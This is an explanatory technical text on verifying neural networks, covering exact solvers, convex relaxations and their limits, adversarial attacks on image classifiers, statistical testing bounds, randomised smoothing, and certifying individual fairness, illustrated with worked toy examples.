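Before verifiers designed for neural networks became common, researchers translated networks into problems that general-purpose solvers could already handle. One such format is the mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each undecided ReLU, the encoding introduces a switch δ and five conditions:

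h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ uδ,  h ≤ z − l(1 − δ),  δ ∈ {0, 1}.

If δ = 0, the first and third conditions force h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The conditions therefore describe the ReLU exactly. To check the example, we add the equations for z₁, z₂ and y, the limits on the inputs, and the condition y ≤ 0. Any solution would be a counterexample, but the solver finds none, so y is always above 0.

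Solvers for such programs usually begin by letting each δ take any value from 0 to 1. The largest h that the conditions then allow is u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper line from linear relaxation. In the example, the loosened program has a solution at the input (1, 0) with both switches at 3/4, both h values at 1.5 and y at 0. No run of the network produces these values, so the solver solves the program again with one switch fixed at 0, and then with it fixed at 1. This is another form of branch and bound.

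The values of l and u must be known beforehand, and tight bounds make the program much easier to solve. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe the verifier MIPVerify, which computes them in stages. It starts with intervals and uses slower, more precise methods only where better ranges could still tighten the program.

Other exact methods use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which decide whether a formula that combines arithmetic with "and", "or" and "not" has a solution. Each ReLU is written as "either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0". A solver that immediately split every neuron into these two cases would have to handle every combination of cases. Reluplex, the method that Katz and colleagues used on ACAS Xu, postpones the splits. It first looks for values that satisfy the linear conditions, even if some h values don't match their z values as the ReLU requires. In the example, it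 might start with x₁ = x₂ = 0, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, which makes y = 0, although both h values should be 0. Reluplex then corrects one mismatch at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only if the number of corrections to that neuron exceeds a set limit.

A newer tool, NeuralSAT, borrows another technique from logic solvers, conflict-driven clause learning. When a combination of on and off states leads to a contradiction, the tool works out which of those states caused it and records that they cannot occur together. It can then skip every later case that contains all of them.

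### Why the number of cases can explode

Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so n of them can give up to 2ⁿ. If all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network were undecided, that would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. But many combinations of on and off neurons are impossible. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches between on and off along a straight line. Since n lines cut the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces, 300 neurons give at most 45,151 cases. The maximum rises steeply with more inputs and layers.

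Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is a counterexample, which a computer can check by running the network on it. A method that solved an NP-complete problem quickly in all cases could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

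The classic NP-complete problem is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true, and a ReLU network can represent such a formula. Take two statements a and b and the formula

(a or b) and (not a or not b).

The network's inputs are a and b, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The first bracket is false only if both inputs are 0, and ReLU(1 − a − b) is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The second bracket is false only if both inputs are 1, and ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. If the two terms sum to 0, the formula is true.

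The inputs of a network can also be fractions, and a = b = ½ would make both terms 0 without making either statement true or false. To exclude this, we add a − ReLU(2a − 1), which equals a or 1 − a, whichever is smaller, and is therefore 0 only if a is 0 or 1. With the same term for b, the output is

s = ReLU(1 − a − b) + ReLU(a + b − 1) + a − ReLU(2a − 1) + b − ReLU(2b − 1).

The value of s is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when a and b are each 0 or 1 and make the formula true. If we use a verifier to check whether s is above 0 for all inputs between 0 and 1, it should return a counterexample such as (1, 0), which is a solution of the formula. If we add the brackets (a or not b) and (not a or b), no values of a and b make the formula true, and s never falls below 1. The same construction works for longer formulas, with one ReLU for each bracket and a few for each statement. A fast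 and complete verifier would therefore also solve logical formulas quickly.

So no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. This is a worst-case result, and networks built from difficult formulas may have little in common with networks trained on data. The difficulty also depends on the size of the region. If both inputs of the example stay within 0.1 of the point (0.5, 0), then z₁ and z₂ both lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so both neurons are on and the verifier doesn't need to split the problem into cases.

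Two networks of the same design can also differ greatly in how hard they are to verify, so size alone is a poor guide to how long a proof will take. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a mixed-integer solver up to an hour for each image of a handwritten digit. Their networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. One network was trained in the ordinary way and tested with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel. The solver could show only that between 20 and 49 percent of the images could be misclassified within that limit. Another network was trained using a verifier's bounds. The solver settled every image for that network and found that 14.45 percent could be misclassified, even though the permitted change was more than three times as large.

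NP-completeness also does not rule out fast verifiers that sometimes return "unknown". Interval propagation and linear relaxation are both of this kind, and their practical value depends on how often they return "unknown".

### The convex relaxation barrier

Finding better lines can improve linear relaxation only up to a limit. For an undecided ReLU, the tightest relaxation based on the range [l, u] alone uses the upper line and both lower lines, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. These lines enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains the graph of the ReLU. Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of verifiers, including CROWN and DeepPoly, all solve or approximate the problem in which each ReLU is replaced by its triangle, so none of them can get a better bound than the exact solution of that problem. They also proved that some methods based on the dual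 problem, which had seemed able to do better, reach the same limit. They named this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

The example is already at the barrier. The ranges [−2, 2] are exact and the upper lines are the best available, but the bound is 0 while the true minimum is 1. At the input (1, 0), the triangles allow h₁ and h₂ to both be 1.5, and no choice of lower lines can rule out those values.

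To see whether the barrier matters in practice, the researchers measured how far existing verifiers were from it. They solved the triangle problem exactly, with two linear programs for every hidden neuron, on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. One experiment tested a digit classifier trained with adversarial examples, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. A fast relaxation failed to prove robustness for 71 percent of the test images, and the exact triangle solution still failed for 62 percent. The mixed-integer solver, limited to one hour per image, failed for only 34 percent. At least 27 percent of the images were therefore provably robust, but even the best relaxation could not prove it.

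They also compared the largest radius that the relaxations could certify with the smallest radius at which a search found a counterexample. For digit classifiers trained in the ordinary way or on adversarial examples, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller. The ratio in the two-neuron example is also 1.5, since the relaxation proves the property for r below 1 and the property holds for r below 1.5. These comparisons used only ten images from each data set, and part of the gap may be due to the search missing closer counterexamples. Missed counterexamples don't affect the comparison with the mixed-integer solver, because both methods there produce proofs.

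The barrier mattered much less for networks trained with a verifier's bounds. On the network that the mixed-integer solver had settled at 14.45 percent, the exact triangle solution left 17.24 percent unproved. Salman and colleagues say the barrier will be a problem for only some applications.

### Ways past the barrier

Relaxations lose a little precision at each undecided neuron. They also lose precision by treating the neurons of a layer separately and by carrying errors from one layer to the next. Splitting neurons removes the first kind of loss but creates more cases to check, so researchers have looked for ways to tighten each bound and reduce the number of splits needed.

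**Optimised bounds.** Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so a verifier can search for the slopes that give the tightest bound for the property. In the example, if both slopes are α, the lower bound on h₁ + h₂ − x₁ is (2α − 1)x₁. The smallest value of this bound is −1 if α is 0 or 1, but 0 if α is ½, which is the true minimum of h₁ + h₂ − x₁. The method α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes of a network by following gradients, much as training adjusts weights. This makes the bounds much tighter with little extra computation, but they still cannot pass the barrier, because every such line lies on or below the triangle. Adjusting the slopes does not change the bound on y, which uses only upper lines.

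**Tighter bounds on single neurons.** The triangle relates h₁ only to the sum z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and ignores the separate limits on x₁ and x₂. Since x₁ is at most 1, h₁ is at most 1 + x₂, and h₂ is likewise at most 1 − x₂. Adding these bounds gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, so y ≥ 1, which is the exact answer. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops this approach and passes the barrier while bounding one neuron at a time. Its fast version proved more than the strongest method limited to triangles. Singh and colleagues point out that such relaxations can require exponentially many inequalities, so an algorithm has to pick out the useful ones.

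**Multi-neuron relaxations and cutting planes.** A verifier can also bound a group of neurons jointly. In the example, z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ can't exceed 2, and considering both neurons together yields h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 directly. Using larger groups, or more groups, gives better bounds but takes longer. Cutting planes are extra inequalities that hold for every actual run of the network but exclude some of the false solutions a relaxation allows. The inequality h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 is a cutting plane that excludes the point where h₁ and h₂ are both 1.5. Cutting planes can link neurons in different layers, and a verifier can look for new ones during branch and bound.

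**Clipping.** Branch and bound produces useful information that verifiers used to make little use of. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), existing tools computed the ranges of the hidden neurons once at the start and then improved only the bounds on the output, because updating every hidden neuron after every split would have taken too long. Clipping updates these ranges with little extra computation by reusing linear inequalities that the verifier has already computed.

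Some of these inequalities come from assuming that a counterexample exists. In the example, a counterexample must have y ≤ 0, and linear relaxation has already shown that y ≥ 1 − x₁. Together these imply x₁ ≥ 1, so a counterexample could only lie on the right edge of the square, where x₁ = 1 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. On this edge, z₁ = 1 + x₂ and z₂ = 1 − x₂ are never negative, so both neurons are on and y = 3 − (1 + x₂) − (1 − x₂) = 1. This contradicts y ≤ 0, which completes the proof without any splits.

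Zhou and colleagues call this step relaxed clipping. It shrinks the input region to a smaller box, then recomputes the ranges of all hidden neurons from linear bounds already in memory. In one network with 800 to 1,600 undecided neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for propagating all the bounds again.

A box can be a poor fit for the region that remains. If neuron 1 is off, then x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, which cuts the square along a diagonal. The smallest box around the remaining triangle is the whole square, so relaxed clipping gains nothing. Complete clipping uses the diagonal itself. Suppose the verifier needs an upper bound on 2x₁ + x₂ for a neuron in a later layer. Over the whole square the maximum is 3. But x₁ + x₂ is never positive in this case, so for any β ≥ 0,

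2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂) ≤ |2 − β| + |1 − β|.

The right-hand side is smallest for β between 1 and 2, where it equals 1. The best β is quick to find because the expression bends only where one of the coefficients becomes 0, here at β = 1 and β = 2, and it always reaches its minimum at such a point or at β = 0. With several inequalities, the method adjusts one β at a time. In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, one round of these adjustments took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while a commercial linear-programming solver took 2.47 seconds to produce bounds of similar quality.

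Clip-and-Verify is now part of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2025 verification competition. According to its developers' description in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, the tool combines optimised slopes with branch and bound, cutting planes and clipping, and for smaller networks it passes tight ranges to a mixed-integer solver. Zhou and colleagues report that clipping reduced the number of cases by 96 percent in the best result among many benchmarks, though the worst case remains exponential. On one family of control problems, the developers report that clipping cut problem size and running time by more than half.

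## What do failed attacks and random tests show?

A verifier can run for hours and still return "unknown". People who need some evidence about the network then usually test it by running it on many inputs. They may search for a counterexample, which security researchers call attacking the network, or try random inputs and count the failures. Both methods take far less computation than a proof and work on networks of any size, but people often draw stronger conclusions than the results support.

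### Following the gradient

Most attacks adapt the method used in training. Training computes how the error changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the error, after computing how the error changes with each pixel. If a step takes the image outside the perturbation set, the program moves it back to the nearest permitted image. The program repeats these steps until the label changes or it reaches its step limit, in which case it often tries again from another random starting point. The search can be long. Kaulen and colleagues report that the developers of α,β-CROWN, when preparing a benchmark for the verification competition, removed every image whose label an attack could change with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts.

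The two-neuron network used earlier to explain verifiers also shows how a search can fail. Its output is

y = 3 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with both inputs between −1 and 1. As before, the claim that y is always above 1.5 is false. A search for a counterexample that starts at (0.2, 0.1) succeeds easily. Both neurons are on there, so y = 3 − 2x₁, and the gradient leads the search to larger values of x₁ until y falls to 1. But if the search starts at (−0.5, 0), both neurons are off, y is 3 at every nearby point, and the gradient is zero. The search never moves.

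The flat region covers a quarter of the square, so a search from one random starting point fails a quarter of the time. Ten independent starting points all land in the flat region only about once in a million attempts. But we know this only because we can draw the whole region. For a network with thousands of inputs, nobody knows what fraction of starting points the search would fail from.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang define the maximal safe radius of an input as its distance to the nearest point where the network's decision changes. If there is a counterexample at distance 0.2 and a verifier proves that there are none within distance 0.1, the radius is at least 0.1 and at most 0.2. An attack that fails to find a counterexample doesn't narrow this range.

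### Defences that hid the gradient

After the discovery of adversarial examples, researchers proposed many defences and tested them with the attacks they had. Some defences stopped these attacks without removing the counterexamples. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few grey levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a search gets stuck as it did at (−0.5, 0). An attacker can get around this by computing the output with the rounding, but the gradient as if the rounding left every pixel unchanged. This gradient is only approximate, but it often leads to a counterexample.

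Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this technique in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences published at a leading machine learning conference that year, and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless or misleading to an attacker. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke another thirteen defences, even though the designers had tried to test them with attacks adapted to each defence.

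Part of the problem was that each team chose and tuned its own attacks. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Three of them use gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs only black-box access. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in a large study, AutoAttack gave lower robustness figures for almost all the defences than their original papers did.

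RobustBench is also a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. Its maintainers accept only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and don't run an optimisation loop to produce their output. According to its documentation, defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

### The best results so far

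The leaderboard's largest category uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3 percent of its range. Robust accuracy is the share of the 10,000 test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. An ordinary network with an accuracy of 94.78 percent on unaltered images has a robust accuracy of zero. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench rose from about 66 percent around the end of 2020 to 73.71 percent by April 2026, for a network published in 2024. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report 74.97 percent in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, but their network was not on the April 2026 list.

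Most of these networks are robust because of adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data and usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 41 of the CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same design and finds that the robust ones are on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

All these robust accuracies are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. For one small network on the list, a verifier also gives a lower limit by proving robustness for 32.24 percent of the images. The attacks fail on 32.64 percent, so only 40 of the 10,000 images are undecided. This network is not very useful, since it classifies only 44.73 percent of unaltered images correctly. The leaderboard gives no proven lower limit for any of its leading networks.

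The figures can also fall after publication. MeanSparse is a method that modifies a network after training. When its developers applied it to the leading CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy under AutoAttack seemed to rise from 73.71 to 75.28 percent. An attack adapted to MeanSparse, using the same kind of approximate gradient as Athalye and colleagues, then reduced it to 73.10 percent. The apparent improvement also disappeared on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. There, RobustBench lists 42.67 percent under AutoAttack for the original network and 44.78 percent with MeanSparse, which the adapted attack reduced to 42.25 percent. Bunzel still gives 75.28 percent for the most robust CIFAR-10 network.

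For 94 of the 98 robust networks on the CIFAR-10 list, the lowest known robust accuracy is within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's result. Stronger attacks lowered the robust accuracy of the other four by 2 to 11 points. The close agreement on the 94 could mean that AutoAttack is rarely far wrong, or that few people have tried stronger attacks on them.

One can also test the attacks themselves. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which ranks attacks by how close they come to the smallest input change that makes a network fail. That smallest change is usually unknown, so AttackBench compares each attack with the best result from all the attacks it tests. If all the attacks miss the same counterexample, the ranking will not reveal that they missed it.

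### What random tests can prove

Random testing can support a precise statement, but about how often a network fails instead of whether it can fail. Suppose the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, such as pictures from one camera on one stretch of road, and the network fails on a fraction q of them. The probability of no failure in n tests is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ e^(−qn).

If q is 3/n or more, this probability is at most e⁻³, which is just under 5 percent. So if a network passes n tests without a failure, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that q is below 3/n. Passing 10,000 tests shows that the network fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 inputs. Showing that it fails on fewer than one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure. The 95 percent refers to the testing method, which leads to a false conclusion at most one time in twenty when q is 3/n or more.

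Most networks make some errors, so we need a bound that allows for them. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, provides one. If a is the network's true accuracy and â is its accuracy on n fresh random examples, then for any margin t,

P(|â − a| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). For 10,000 examples, t is about 0.0136, so the measured accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95 percent confidence. The formula doesn't include the number of weights, so the margin is the same for networks of any size.

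The developers must not have used the examples to train or choose the network. If they test 98 networks on the same 10,000 images and want a margin that holds for all of them at once, the factor 2 in the inequality becomes 2 × 98, and the margin grows to 2.0 points. This margin is valid only if they chose all 98 networks before seeing any of the scores. On a public leaderboard, developers can see earlier scores before they choose later networks.

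The same margin applies to robust accuracy under a fixed attack, since each image is again either a success or a failure. Wu and colleagues' result is 1.26 points above the leaderboard's best, which is less than the margin for either score. Comparing the two networks image by image could show more precisely which is more robust. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the test images to save computation, which increases the margin to 2.7 points. It reports scores about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

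### Why random tests miss what an attacker finds

Both bounds assume that inputs come at random from a distribution, but an attacker chooses them. For example, suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of 784 pixels by a weight and adding the results, and that all the weights have the same size w, though some are positive and others negative. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε in the harmful direction lowers the score by 784εw. If the direction of each change is random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by only about √784εw = 28εw.

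Suppose the label changes when the score falls by 392εw, half the drop the attacker can cause. By Hoeffding's inequality, a random change lowers the score that much with probability at most e⁻⁹⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. No practical number of random tests would find the failure, but an attacker who follows the gradient finds it in one step. The 3/n bound is still correct, because the failure rate under random changes is tiny.

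SobolBox, entered in the 2025 verification competition by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples a network's outputs at points spread evenly over the input region. It then uses local optimisation to look for higher and lower outputs, and treats the most extreme ones it finds as the limits of the output range. If this range satisfies the specification, SobolBox returns "holds". The tool's description calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". The 3/n bound doesn't directly apply to them, because the points are not independent random draws.

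The competition's organisers usually don't know the correct answers in advance, so they accept "holds" unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. They scored the tools under two rules. The stricter rule accepts a counterexample only if it breaks the property when the organisers run the network on their own computer. Under this rule, Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 wrong or unsupported answers from SobolBox and no more than 5 from any other tool. The looser rule also accepts counterexamples that miss by up to a millionth, because rounding can make the same input break a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. Under the looser rule, SobolBox had 437 wrong or unsupported answers, and the organisers accepted 740 of its "holds" answers, down from 1,122.

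The 55 cases are stronger evidence against sampling than the 437, because SobolBox may have been right in some of the other 382 if the output came within a millionth of the limit without crossing it. Tools that use proofs also did worse under the looser rule, though none of them had more than 20 wrong or unsupported answers. But some of the 55 may be violations that SobolBox reported without a working counterexample, rather than false claims that a property holds.

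### Randomised smoothing

Random tests reveal little about a network's worst case because its decision can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. Randomised smoothing avoids this by replacing the network's decision with a vote over many noisy copies of the input, whose probabilities change only gradually as the input changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

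If f is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + δ) = c), where δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

This means that every pixel gets independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. For a large network, nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, so a program estimates them in three steps:

1. It runs f on a small batch of noisy copies and takes the most common class as its guess for g(x).
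2. It runs f on a larger, fresh batch and counts how often this class appears. From the count, it computes a lower limit p on the true probability of the class, with a chosen confidence such as 99.9 percent.
3. If p is above ½, it returns the class and a radius R. Otherwise it declines to answer.

The radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of this function. Within a distance R of x, the smoothed classifier always returns the same class. The distance here is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

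For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.326, so R is about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an attacker could turn one black pixel white, or change all 784 pixels of a digit image by 0.04, without changing the answer.

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives a more general formula, which also uses an upper limit p₂ on the probability of the second most likely class:

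R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

If we know only that the second class's p₂ is at most 1 − p, this becomes the simpler formula, because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p).

To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the class is "cat" and an attacker moves the input from x to x′, a distance r away. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it. All we know is that f returns "cat" on some region that contains a share p of the cloud around x. We need to find the smallest share of the cloud around x′ that this region could contain.

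The share is smallest if the region consists of the points that are most typical of the cloud around x compared with the cloud around x′. For normal noise, this comparison depends only on how far a point lies in the direction from x to x′. The worst region therefore contains every point up to some distance t in that direction and none beyond it. (This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.) To contain a share p of the cloud around x, the region must extend to t = σΦ⁻¹(p). Its share of the cloud around x′ is then

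Φ((t − r)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

When r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), this is above ½ and "cat" still wins the vote. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, moving the input by 1 reduces the worst-case share from 0.99 to 0.63, and moving it by 1.16 reduces the share to about ½.

The proof uses no information about f except p, so smoothing works with any architecture and needs only black-box access. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with formal verifiers, most of which depend on the details of the architecture and handle only networks much smaller than those used in practice.

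### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original network f. Suppose f mislabels one exact image x of a cat as a dog but labels every other nearby image correctly. Random noise almost never leaves x exactly unchanged, so nearly every noisy copy gets the label "cat". The smoothed classifier then has a large certified radius around x, even though the original network gets x wrong. Anyone relying on the certificate therefore has to use the voting procedure, which runs the network many times for each input.

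The certificate can also be wrong, because the program estimates p from a finite sample. If 990 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the estimate is 0.99, but the lower limit at 99.9 percent confidence is about 0.976. With σ = 0.5, using the lower limit reduces the radius from 1.16 to about 1.

Even if all the copies get the same label, p stays below 1. If the true probability of the label is p, the chance that n copies all get it is pⁿ. With an allowed error probability of α, the highest lower limit that n copies can support is therefore p = α^(1/n). This is the same reasoning as for "no failure in n tests", but usually with a stricter confidence level. It puts a ceiling on the radius, as these values for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001 show:

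| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit p | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Using a thousand times as many copies increases the radius by less than a factor of two. A larger σ raises the maximum radius but makes the noisy images harder to classify, which lowers p.

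*LipNeXt* (2026) proposes a rival method that limits how much a network can magnify a change, and so gives certificates with no chance of error. The paper argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses even though its error rate is typically below 0.1 percent, and that reducing this rate requires many more noisy copies. The formula for unanimous votes suggests a smaller increase. The limit p depends on ln(1/α)/n, so reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius.

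The number of copies is a more serious problem, even without lowering the error rate. *LipNeXt* puts it at thousands to tens of thousands per image, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* at tens or hundreds of thousands. A self-driving car that processes many frames a second could hardly process that many copies of each one. Researchers were still looking for certificates that need less computation, for example in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026).

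### Noise and high-dimensional images

An ordinary network classifies noisy images poorly, so smoothing one without other changes gives a poor classifier. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the original network on noisy images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, their smoothed classifier was provably correct within a radius of 0.5 for 49 percent of the test images. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 percent by removing the noise with a diffusion model, a kind of generative model, before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. The cleaned images still differ from real photographs, and this can mislead the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses this problem.

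These percentages cannot be compared directly with those on RobustBench's main list, because the two sets of results measure the size of a change differently. Smoothing with normal noise limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, while RobustBench's main list limits the change in each colour value. If an attacker changes each of d values by ε, the Euclidean length is ε√d, so a radius R covers all such changes only if ε is at most R/√d.

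A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a radius of 1.16 covers changes of up to about 5/255 per value, compared with the leaderboard's limit of 8/255. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, the same radius covers less than 1/255, the smallest change in an ordinary image file. The leaderboard's limit for ImageNet is 4/255, which would require a radius of about 6.1. Reaching that radius with 100,000 unanimous copies and α = 0.001 requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 1.6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would leave very little of the picture recognisable.

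Other kinds of noise don't solve this problem. Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that a smoothing method can guarantee robustness to changes of up to ε per value for every possible original classifier only if the noise in nearly every pixel grows at least in proportion to ε√d. Their result doesn't rule out better guarantees for a particular network, but proving them would require information about that network beyond its votes on noisy images.

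## Can a trained network be certified as fair?

A robustness specification compares an input with slightly altered versions of it. Many fairness specifications also compare inputs, but these inputs describe people and can differ greatly. For example, changing an applicant's recorded sex from female to male is the largest change that attribute allows, but it should not affect a fair network's output. Other fairness measures compare averages, such as the shares of women and men who get a loan. These averages depend on who applies as well as on the network, so analysis of the fixed model alone cannot determine them.

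### Properties of the network and properties of a population

Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar decisions. John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, use a definition that goes back to Dwork and colleagues in 2012. It needs a distance d between people, a distance D between outputs, and two thresholds:

for all x and x′, if d(x, x′) ≤ ε then D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ.

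For a yes-or-no decision, the second half becomes f(x) = f(x′). This is global robustness with a distance chosen for comparing people. John and colleagues set a separate limit for each attribute, so a specification can allow two applicants' ages to differ by up to five years, require their occupations to match, and allow any difference in race.

If the limit is zero for everything except the protected attributes, the result is dependency fairness, which means that changing only a protected attribute never changes the decision. Some researchers call this causal fairness, and others call it individual fairness. Biswas and Rajan (2022) point out in *Fairify* that looser limits make the requirement stricter. A network that gives the same decision to people whose ages differ by up to five years also gives the same decision to people of the same age.

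Group measures compare statistics. For a lender, the main ones are:

| Measure | Requirement | What it depends on besides the network |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency fairness | Changing only a protected attribute never changes the decision | The list of protected attributes |
| Individual fairness | Similar people get the same decision | A definition of "similar" |
| Demographic parity | Every group has the same approval rate | Who is in each group |
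| Equal opportunity | Among people who would repay, every group has the same approval rate | Who is in each group, and who would repay |
| Equalised odds | The same, and also among people who would not repay | Who is in each group, and who would repay |
| Predictive parity | Among approved people, the same share repays in every group | Who is in each group, and who would repay |

Suppose a network approves every loan applicant with an income above 40,000 and ignores everything else. It satisfies dependency fairness for race and sex wherever the lender uses it. In a town where half of each group earns more than 40,000, the approval rates are equal. In another town, 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other earn that much, so the ratio of the approval rates is 0.5. Under American employment guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The network would therefore pass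 that test in the first town and fail it in the second with the same weights.

A network can also approve two groups at equal rates while discriminating against individuals. Suppose it approves only men under 40 and women aged 40 or over, and half of each sex is under 40. Both sexes then have an approval rate of 50 percent, but every applicant would get the opposite decision if their sex were different. Biswas and Rajan chose to verify individual fairness partly because group measures don't detect discrimination that affects both groups equally.

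### Running two copies side by side

An ordinary verifier reasons about one run of a network, but a violation of individual fairness involves two. The standard solution is to build a larger network that contains two copies of the original, which Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, call a product network. Each weight matrix W becomes

| | |
|---|---|
| W | 0 |
| 0 | W |

and the input is a pair (x, x′). The zeros keep the copies from influencing each other. A final layer computes |h(x) − h(x′)|, where h is the decision, 0 or 1. It needs only two ReLU units, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). The specification is now an ordinary one: if every attribute of x is within its limit of the same attribute of x′, the output must be 0. An existing verifier can check this, and any counterexample it returns is a pair of people whom the network treats differently. In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, users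 can declare the two copies directly.

The construction makes the problem much harder. If n neurons in one copy are undecided, the pair can have up to 4ⁿ cases instead of 2ⁿ. The inputs also range over all possible people instead of a small neighbourhood, so more neurons are undecided.

The verifier also has to use the fact that the two copies share most of their inputs. Take the lender's rule again, with the score s = income − 40, in thousands, and incomes from 0 to 100. If the verifier computes a range for each copy separately, it gets −40 to 60 both times and can't rule out that one score is positive and the other negative. If it uses the shared income, it finds that the scores are identical, which proves fairness for everyone.

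It is also possible to keep the two ranges separate and split the inputs until both ranges fall on the same side of the threshold. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, do this and illustrate it with a small network for hiring decisions. Its inputs are an interview score x₁ from 1 to 5, the applicant's sex x₂ (0 for female, 1 for male) and years of experience x₃ from 0 to 5:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2x₃)

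h₂ = ReLU(−0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.4x₃)

y = 0.2h₁ − h₂

The network recommends an applicant if y is above 0. A woman with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience gets y = 0.12, while a man with the same record gets −0.48, so the network is unfair to him.

There are 30 combinations of interview score and experience, each giving a woman and a man to compare. Over all 30 pairs, the tool's range for y is −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both ranges include 0, so the tool can't yet prove any pair fair. It then splits the pairs by interview score, which has the most influence on the output. For scores of 4 and 5, both ranges lie above 0, so the network recommends everyone and all 12 pairs are fair. After another split, the tool also proves that the six pairs with a score of 3 are fair, which brings the proven share to 60 percent. Checking all 30 pairs by hand shows that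 24, or 80 percent, are fair, so 60 percent is a valid lower limit.

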